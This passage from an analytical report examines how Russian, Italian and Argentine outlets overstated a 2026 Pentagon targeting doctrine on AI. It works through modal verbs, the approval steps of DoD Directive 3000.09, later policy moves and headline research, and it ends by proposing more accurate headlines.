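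Even this kind of monitoring can fail, as the 2003 Patriot accidents showed. The case for it weakens as the weapons move away from the ship. ARI warns that autonomy is spreading from tightly limited settings into ground operations and cities, where an operator has to tell a launcher from a timber truck, or a barracks from a school. A weapon that searches for launchers along forest roads would not qualify for the missile-defense exemption, even with an operator watching. Without a waiver, senior officials would have to approve it twice before any unit could use it.

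## What the doctrine permits, predicts and orders

The Pentagon could say that US forces may one day need a drone that hunts missile launchers on its own, permit units to use one, order them to use one, or report that they have used one. Readers should draw different conclusions from each, because a forecast doesn't commit anyone to act, and units may go years without using a drone they are permitted to use.

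These differences are easy to miss in English because the same verb can have more than one meaning. "May" gives permission in "commanders may use the drone" but expresses a possibility in "the speed of combat may require the drone". "Will" is usually a forecast in a newspaper and an order in Pentagon policy. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) states that autonomous weapons "will go through" rigorous testing, which is an instruction to test them.

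### "May", "will" and "does"

The doctrine's sentence about fully autonomous systems is a forecast that the speed of combat and the progress of adversaries "may require" them. The Pentagon does not itself require them in that sentence. Sputnik uses the Chinese verb 要求, which can also mean "demand", but its subject is still the pace of war.

The passage about AI that initiates actions could be a forecast or a permission, because the published phrase has no main verb. It is unlikely to be an order, since no account gives a system, unit or date. The warning about over-reliance comes closest to an instruction, but it would be an instruction for staff to check AI more, not to use it more. No reported passage states that US forces already have a weapon that picks its own targets.

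| Wording | Where it appears | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| "may require" fully autonomous systems | Doctrine | Possible future |
| "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" | Doctrine | Possible future or permission |
| Warning against "over-reliance on AI output" | Doctrine | Advice, close to an order |
| "allows" AI a greater role | Sputnik's headline | Permission |
| "will entrust" AI with choosing targets | Life.ru's headline | Future, presented as settled |
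| "giving AI the green light" to engage in combat | Punto Informatico's summary | Permission |
| "entrusts" attacks to algorithms | Punto Informatico's headline | Report of something happening now |

"May" became "will" in stages, not through a single mistranslation. Bloomberg's "sees" expresses an expectation, and Sputnik's first sentence is just as cautious. Life.ru's first paragraph turns that expectation into a plan by reporting that the Pentagon stated AI will get a more important role. The site's headline then describes that role as choosing targets. The only "may" left on the page is in the sentence about full autonomy.

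Punto Informatico left out that sentence, and with it the "may". It used the present tense because it treated the doctrine as a decision that takes effect on approval, as a law might. Approving a doctrine doesn't put a weapon into service, whereas if Congress bans a weapon from 1 January, a headline saying that the United States bans it is correct on that day, whatever happens on the battlefield. To justify "entrusts", the paper would have needed evidence from outside the doctrine, such as an approval for a particular weapon.

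### From a proposal to the first shot

Suppose the Army wants an armed drone that searches forest roads for launchers and attacks them while an operator watches. Under the 2023 directive, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They decide before formal development, which starts roughly when engineers finish proving the technology and begin designing the product. Among other things, they check that the way the drone picks targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. By then, lawyers must have completed a preliminary review and the Army must have a plan for testing.

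Testing has to be realistic and include an enemy trying to defeat the drone, perhaps by building plywood launchers or covering real ones with tarpaulins. Testers also look for unexpected behavior, and the Army has to show that it can reprogram the drone quickly if something goes wrong. The directive ties the standard to how bad the consequences of a mistake could be, and sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks. It accepts some risk, and the Department of Defense explains that minimizing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

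Senior officials must review the drone again before it is fielded, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment instead of the under secretary for research and engineering. By then the lawyers must have finished a full review of whether the drone is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so soldiers could try the drone out earlier.

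Approval covers a particular use. If officials approved the drone for use against launchers in forests and the Army later wanted to use it against supply trucks in a city, the Army would probably have to put it through both reviews again because the targets and surroundings had changed. A regional commander may use the drone only as it was tested and approved, and must still decide whether to use it in a given operation. The rules of engagement might require an officer to approve every shot, even though the Pentagon has approved a drone that can fire on its own.

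The deputy secretary's waiver for urgent cases does not cover the directive's separate provisions on testing and on the services' legal reviews, so those duties apparently still apply.

| Step | Who is responsible | Can the targeting doctrine change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | No |
| Legal review | The service that wants the weapon, with the Pentagon's general counsel | No |
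| Testing | The service, with oversight from Pentagon test officials | No |
| Approval before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Only indirectly, by supplying guidance that the reviewers look for |
| Rules of engagement | The chain of command | No, though it can advise staff on applying them |
| Decision to use the weapon | The commander | It can guide the decision, but the commander may depart from it |

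The directive makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for joint doctrine on autonomous weapons, but that doctrine must be "in accordance with this directive", so a sentence in the targeting doctrine can't approve the Army's drone. However, the officials who decide whether to field a weapon must verify that adequate doctrine exists for it, and a passage on how to monitor AI that initiates actions could help meet that requirement. The drafters may have been preparing for weapons that other officials would approve later.

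Doctrine matters more for systems outside the directive, which include unarmed aircraft and any software that is not part of a weapon. If the Joint Chiefs want a program to nominate targets unprompted, or a surveillance drone to redirect itself, they don't need the two senior reviews. A sentence in the doctrine permitting such uses could change how staff work as soon as units have suitable software. So the revision could change how targets are chosen, if choosing loosely includes proposing them, more than it could change who or what starts an attack.

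Outsiders can't easily tell how well these rules work in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report in which a congressional watchdog found that the department's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its AI guidelines. The projects it surveyed included some for target recognition. The directive makes consistency with the department's AI principles a condition of approval, and the finding is a reason to doubt that officials always enforce that condition, though it does not show that any weapon skipped senior review.

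### The January strategy and the June memorandum

Other decisions in 2026 support Life.ru's claims about the future more than the doctrine does. In January the Pentagon issued its strategy for military dominance through AI. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the department responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions.

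The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to be free to use commercial models in fully autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon had built such a weapon or decided to. "Any lawful use" is a permission that removes the supplier's veto but leaves in place the reviews that the directive requires.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum orders an update to the directive but does not order the military to field a weapon.

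Trump's instructions for the new text contain competing aims. The update must be consistent with a general policy of both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Another part of the memorandum calls for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that commanders remain accountable "at every level".

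The memorandum's definition of "controllability" may be the most important detail. Under this definition, people control a system if they can follow what it does and what results, and "take corrective action" when necessary. This nearly matches the doctrine's phrase about human monitoring with a power to step in. The definition does not require anyone to approve an action before the machine takes it. Officials could use it to write a directive that describes every weapon it covers as controllable and still lets those weapons fire without prior approval. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that foreign competitors neglect it.

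Once the new guidance is out, the defense secretary must also bring "all relevant policies and guidance" into line with the memorandum. If that includes joint doctrine, the version approved in April may already need another revision.

### Has the new directive appeared?

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. As of early December 2026, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive. The department may have finished the update without publishing it. It cleared the 2023 version for public release, but Trump's memorandum does not require publication of the new one and also calls for a classified annex.

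The new text could loosen the rules or extend them. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared it would loosen them. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked about any change that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes his concern that a hurried rewrite could harm Americans and allies. The six questions his office published include how the update would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon has considered that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that the United States would lose its bases or overflight rights abroad. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June, the day Life.ru's report came out. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

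CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, including its software, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, a program such as Maven might need the approvals that now apply only to weapons. Tan, writing in July, also wanted new definitions, but favored an update over an overhaul. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this obscure policy document had become central to an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate guardrails for AI-assisted bombing.

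Nobody outside the government can tell without the new text whether Life.ru's "will" was right. On 26 June, three weeks after Trump's order, it was reasonable to expect the United States to give AI more targeting work. Life.ru could have cited the memorandum to support that expectation, but its article relies entirely on the doctrine, whose relevant sentence uses "may". The headline is a defensible forecast of American policy, but not an accurate report of what the Pentagon had decided.

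### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), it is meant to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command.

The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's timetable, dated 30 November, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach an initial capability by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. The team was to discuss some of the proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, but its leaders wrote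 that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation.

Despite the name, the command's approved mission is mostly about quantity and cost. Vincent quotes its aims as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that cheap drones should destroy expensive equipment. A drone need not be autonomous, since a pilot can fly it by radio and choose every target. Still, the more drones there are, the harder it is for people to approve each target. Ten operators can pilot ten drones, but with 500 in the air each would have 50 to look after, and commanders would be tempted to let the drones act before anyone approves.

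The command may also take over some of the writing of doctrine. Rossi (2026), in *AutoWarCom, il Pentagono organizza la guerra alla velocità dei droni*, lists doctrine among the command's planned tasks, along with buying, experimenting with and using autonomous systems. Future guidance on when a machine may start an action could then come partly from an organization whose job is to get more such machines into service.

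Hegseth announced a companion study, Project Meridian, on the technologies of future war. *Armi autonome e start-up della Silicon Valley* (Del Monte, 2026) reports that its coordinators are the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, and that their report is due by the end of January 2027. Del Monte also reports that *The New York Times* used the remains of a drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July, eleven days after Bloomberg's report, to reconstruct what observers consider the first Russian attack by fully autonomous drones. Progress by rivals, one of the two conditions in the doctrine's "may require" sentence, was therefore already being met, though the United States could respond with better defenses instead of similar weapons.

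### Congress, and an understanding with China

Congress can stop the Pentagon from relaxing its own rules by putting them into law, which a defense secretary cannot rewrite. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, which would make the directive's review process law. The bill would also require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons, see adequate data about them, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and keep a database of failures and near misses.

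The bill would meaningfully constrain the Pentagon, but it would not rule out what the headlines describe. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would require supervision but not approval of each attack, so an operator who watches the Army's drone and can call it off would seem to satisfy it. The committee also gave more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

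The same draft calls for a robotics and autonomous systems command, nearly four months before Hegseth announced one. The bill had probably not become law by 30 November, since Project Agincourt's leaders were still allowing for a lack of legislation on that date. It is unclear whether the bill still contains the provisions on human judgment.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June is stricter on nuclear weapons, since it would keep AI out of both target selection and launch decisions. The committee adopted only a ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Most of the committee's text on autonomy follows a different bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. Gillibrand's bill was still a separate proposal in July, and there is no sign that it has advanced since.

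The directive does not cover software that proposes targets, but a House provision on AI in targeting and planning might. That provision could therefore matter more to Life.ru's claim than any rule about weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported congressional interest in such controls, but the provision's current status is unclear.

There has been diplomatic pressure too. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account has the two countries keeping AI "always under human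 control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

The understanding on military decisions is so far only one American official's spoken account, and it does not bind anyone at the Pentagon. Even a signed agreement that used Bessent's words might permit AI to initiate attacks while a human monitors it, because a person who watches the machine and can stop it is arguably "involved".

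## Headlines that say more than the articles beneath them

Life.ru's headline said the Pentagon "will entrust" AI with choosing targets, but the full article said that future combat "may" require autonomous systems and that commanders control every decision today. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a paper on news previews, treats a preview as misleading if it gives people a different understanding of the event than the full article would. By that test, the headline is misleading. The damage depends on how many people read past the headline and whether the article corrects their first impression.

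### People who read the article

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, put headlines that stressed a minor point above accurate articles. In the first experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian undergraduates read invented news stories, including one that said burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much further over the long term. Half the students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards, the first group got 58% right and the second group 46%.

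In a second experiment, 47 students read crime reports illustrated with a photograph of someone involved. When the photograph showed a victim but the headline was about the culprit, the students thought worse of the victim. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline steers people toward one interpretation, which they then struggle to revise. Headlines had no effect on memory for opinion pieces.

These were small groups of students at one university. The burglary headline was also true but incomplete, whereas Life.ru's overstates its article. Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane tested overstatement directly in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*. They gave American adults an accurate headline, an exaggerated one or a question, either alone or with the full article, and scored their recall from 0 to 3.

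The first experiment had 629 participants and used a magazine article about white wine and skin cancer. When the headline was accurate, people who read the article scored 0.73 points higher than people who saw only the headline. Reading the article made no difference when the headline was exaggerated.

The second experiment, with 1,674 participants and three other articles, was less discouraging. One article described researchers who had eliminated HIV in 30% of their test mice, and its exaggerated headline left out the percentage. Among people who read the full articles, those with an accurate headline scored 0.19 points higher than those with an exaggerated one. Among all participants the gap was 0.37, which implies a gap of about 0.55 for people who saw only the headline. Reading the article therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the difference. This result deserves more weight than the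 first because the experiment was larger and covered more topics.

The effects were small, and no headline changed how much at risk people felt. Some accurate headlines also contained facts that the exaggerated ones lacked, which probably explains part of the gap. None of the articles was about war. Still, it is a reasonable guess that most people who finish Life.ru's article are better informed than if they had read only the headline, but less informed than if the headline had been better.

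Life.ru only implies that the machine will take over the operator's decisions, which may make the claim harder to correct. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* describes two experiments in which corrections worked less well when a news story had hinted at a false cause than when it had stated one. The defense official's closing assurance is only about the present, so it doesn't correct what Life.ru implies about the future.

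### People who only share the link

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links, shared between 2017 and 2020, and found that about 75% of the time, people forwarded the link without clicking on it. The corresponding author, S. Shyam Sundar, told Penn State that the figure was "a big surprise". People were more likely to share without clicking when the content was politically extreme or matched their own views.

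The 75% figure is a share of forwarded links, so it doesn't mean that 75% of readers stop at the headline. Some people may also have read an article on the news site before sharing it on Facebook. The data come only from Facebook and are at least six years old. Life.ru has share buttons for VK, Odnoklassniki, Telegram and WhatsApp but not Facebook, and people may behave differently on those networks.

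Life.ru's share buttons fill in only the headline and a link. Punto Informatico's LinkedIn button also adds the summary about giving AI the green light to engage in combat. If Facebook's 75% figure held for Life.ru, three-quarters of the people who shared its report would have passed on "will entrust" without opening the article, which contains "may".

An accurate article can also spread a wrong impression further than a false article can, because fact-checkers have little reason to flag it. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* estimates how posts affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million Americans. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive to the people who saw them, but few people did. Unflagged skeptical posts, including true stories about rare deaths after vaccination, had 46 times the total effect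 of the flagged ones. A fact-checker would find little to flag in Life.ru's text either. The number of people who saw its headline is unknown, so its effect could be negligible.

Some readers will search for more information, and the headline may influence that search too. In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) had people choose among headlines and then search again, and found that the headlines' framing changed the follow-up queries. The frames persisted only modestly, and less over time.

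### Why three of the headlines were stronger

Lack of space is the weakest explanation, though the most obvious. Bloomberg's headline and Life.ru's both have ten words. Punto Informatico's has eleven, and the first four are "AI goes to war". Long headlines can also be wrong. *Le Pentagone américain a utilisé Grok AI*, from the French site Developpez.com, has a thirty-word headline in which the Pentagon used Elon Musk's chatbot "to launch" 2,000 missiles at Iran, but according to the summary on the same page, the chatbot helped guide strikes on 2,000 targets. Lack of space may explain why no headline mentions the human monitor, which would take several extra words, but it doesn't explain the choice of the word "entrusts".

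Translation explains little more of the gap between the headlines and the articles. Life.ru's first paragraph renders Bloomberg's phrase as "a more important role", so its writer had understood the phrase and could have used it in the headline. Punto Informatico's article uses the correct word for "actions" just below a subheading about attacks. Sputnik's use of "human control" for "human monitoring" is the clearest change that looks like a translator's, but it makes the story milder.

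Competition for clicks is a more plausible explanation. Punto Informatico's page carries shopping offers and a button for making the site a preferred source on Google. RedUSERS surrounds its article with banners for its own paid publications. Sites like these need visitors, and a headline about Skynet probably attracts more of them than one about a revised manual. But most news sites need visitors, including those with mild headlines, and none of the five has published figures on how its headline performed.

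Caution also seems unlikely to put readers off. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, cite a count in which only 18% of 607 health news stories carried a suitable caveat. They suspect that writers leave caveats out for fear of confusing or boring people. In three of their experiments, caveats made the news seem more cautious without making it less interesting. In a fourth, journalism students in a mock newsroom decided which press releases to publish, and qualifying words in the headlines did not affect their decisions.

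The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Caveats about causality in medical studies linked to more accurate news coverage* describes a trial with real press releases that suggests the same thing. Researchers took 312 releases from nine press offices, toned down the headlines and main claims of some, added caveats to others, did both to a third group and left 89 unchanged. They found no evidence that the cautious releases got less coverage. Health news differs from war news, and neither project counted clicks, so an editor could reasonably remain unconvinced and still delete "may" for fear of losing readers.

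The familiar image of killer robots almost completely explains RedUSERS's Skynet headline. Its phrase "one step closer" is also nearly impossible to disprove, because any military use of AI could count as a step. The same image may have helped Punto Informatico's writer to read "actions" as attacks, since machines that act on their own in films are usually shooting at someone. The Iran war had also made the subject topical. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defense institute, observes that much of the media attention to military AI has centered on targeting in that war. The fault in Life.ru's headline, which doesn't mention robots, is that its verb expresses too much certainty.

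National or state interest, the remaining explanation, seems to fit the headlines poorly. Many readers would suspect it first on seeing Life.ru's notice about money from a Russian ministry, and a Russian outlet with state support may well want the American military to look reckless. But the Russian state owns Sputnik, and Sputnik's headline was the closest of the five to Bloomberg's. The two most alarming headlines came from Argentina and from Italy, an American ally.

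Moscow may want to alarm Russians and to sound reliable to the Chinese, but one strong headline and one mild one, from two Russian outlets, are too little evidence of that. State interest might also show more in which American stories an outlet covers than in the verbs of its headlines. Both Russian outlets covered the doctrine within hours of each other.

Coverage of a later Pentagon story provides a second check. On 21 October 2026, the Russian technology site SecurityLab and its Polish counterpart Geekweek Interia reported on ECHOTRIBBLE, a project to build an AI agent that attacks computer networks. SecurityLab's headline was that the Pentagon wants to use AI agents against enemies. Geekweek Interia's *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów* added that the AI is to "neutralize threats" by itself, though its summary notes that the tool isn't ready. The stronger headline came from Poland,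 a NATO country. But SecurityLab's summary describes the agent as choosing its own route to a target, so the Russian version was milder only in its headline.

### How much five headlines can show

Among the five headlines, Sputnik's shows that state-owned outlets don't always exaggerate, and RedUSERS's shows that outlets not run by a Russian ministry sometimes do.

These five headlines can't show how often Russian or other sites exaggerate. One of the two Russian headlines is clearly stronger than its article, as are two of the other three. A milder verb in Life.ru's headline would have reduced the Russian count to zero, and a harsher one in Sputnik's would have raised it to two. If Russian sites exaggerated 60% of such headlines and sites elsewhere 40%, a researcher would need about 100 independent headlines from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These five aren't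 independent, because they all go back to the same story. Alarming headlines are also easier to notice, so a handful collected this way probably contains too many of them.

The pages also don't show why anyone chose a particular word. On many news sites an editor writes the headline and a reporter writes the article, so haste alone could explain a mismatch like Life.ru's. Most likely, Life.ru's headline was a careless or overconfident summary, Punto Informatico's was a misreading that also made a better headline, and RedUSERS's was a joke.

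### Three better headlines

Amoussou's headline, about revising the doctrine and strengthening the place of AI, is accurate but vague. Life.ru could have been more specific by reusing its own first paragraph:

**Пентагон может отвести ИИ более важную роль в выборе целей**
("The Pentagon may give AI a more important role in choosing targets")

This has ten words, like the original, and is one character shorter.

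| Words | Reason |
|---|---|
| "The Pentagon" | It approved the doctrine. "The United States" could suggest a decision by Congress or the president. |
| "may" | The doctrine describes only a possible future. |
| "give" | People decide how much to hand over and can hand over less. "Entrust" suggests that they already have. |
| "AI" | Readers know the term, and "algorithms" would be no more precise. |
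| "a more important role" | AI already proposes targets, so the change is one of degree. |
| "in" | This leaves room for the people who do the rest. |
| "choosing targets" | This is the subject of the doctrine. The original's "for strikes" suggests the final decision to attack, which the known wording doesn't mention. |

Punto Informatico wanted to report the passage about machines that start actions, which is the real news in the doctrine. An English version of a better headline would be:

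**Pentagon envisages AI that starts targeting steps while people monitor**

"Envisages" is slightly stiff, but it covers both permission and expectation, so it fits either reading of the doctrine. "AI that starts" keeps the striking point that the machine acts first. "Targeting" identifies the kind of military work, and "steps", like the original "actions", can include anything from finding a truck to firing at it. "While" makes clear that the person is there at the same time, not approving beforehand. "People" is plainer than "operators", and "monitor" implies less than "control" or "supervise". The first sentence of the article should then say that it is unclear whether the steps include firing, because a headline this short cannot.

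RedUSERS led with full autonomy, and could have had an alarming headline without inventing anything:

**Pentagon: speed of war may require fully autonomous systems**

The headline puts "Pentagon" and a colon before the forecast, so the site doesn't present it as its own. "Speed of war" is one of the drafters' two reasons, and the other, progress by adversaries, can go in the first paragraph. "May require" is the doctrine's wording in three translations. "Fully autonomous" is also the drafters' phrase, and it is dramatic enough that the headline doesn't need to mention Skynet. "Systems" is duller than "weapons", but the quoted sentence doesn't mention weapons.
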